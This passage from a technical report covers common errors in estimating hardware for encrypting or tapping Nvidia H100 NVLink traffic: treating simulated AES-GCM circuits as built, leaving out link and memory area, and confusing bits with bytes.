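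The opposite mistake is to quote a simulated circuit as if it had been built. Satoh's simulated AES-GCM design was meant to exceed 100 Gbit/s at 130 nm. Tripling that figure for 65 nm gives 300 Gbit/s, which would mean 24 circuits could encrypt all of an H100's NVLink traffic. If real chips ran a third slower, it would take 36. In either case, the chip would have no way to receive the data. The AES-GCM pipeline in the 10 Gbit/s module is also a simulated design, but the module needs it to run at only 78 MHz, and the simulation implies a clock of about 330 MHz.

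Leaving out links and memory distorts the estimate even more. At 130 nm, the hash and encryption circuits take up 4.4 mm² of a 30 mm² chip, so an estimate that counted only those circuits would understate the chip's area by a factor of about seven. The links account for more than half of the power.

Mixing up units also causes errors, because network engineers usually count bits and chip designers count bytes. A tap rated at 100 Gbit/s can handle only an eighth of a server connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's figure of 900 gigabytes a second for NVLink is the total for both directions, so a tap on outgoing data alone would receive half as much.
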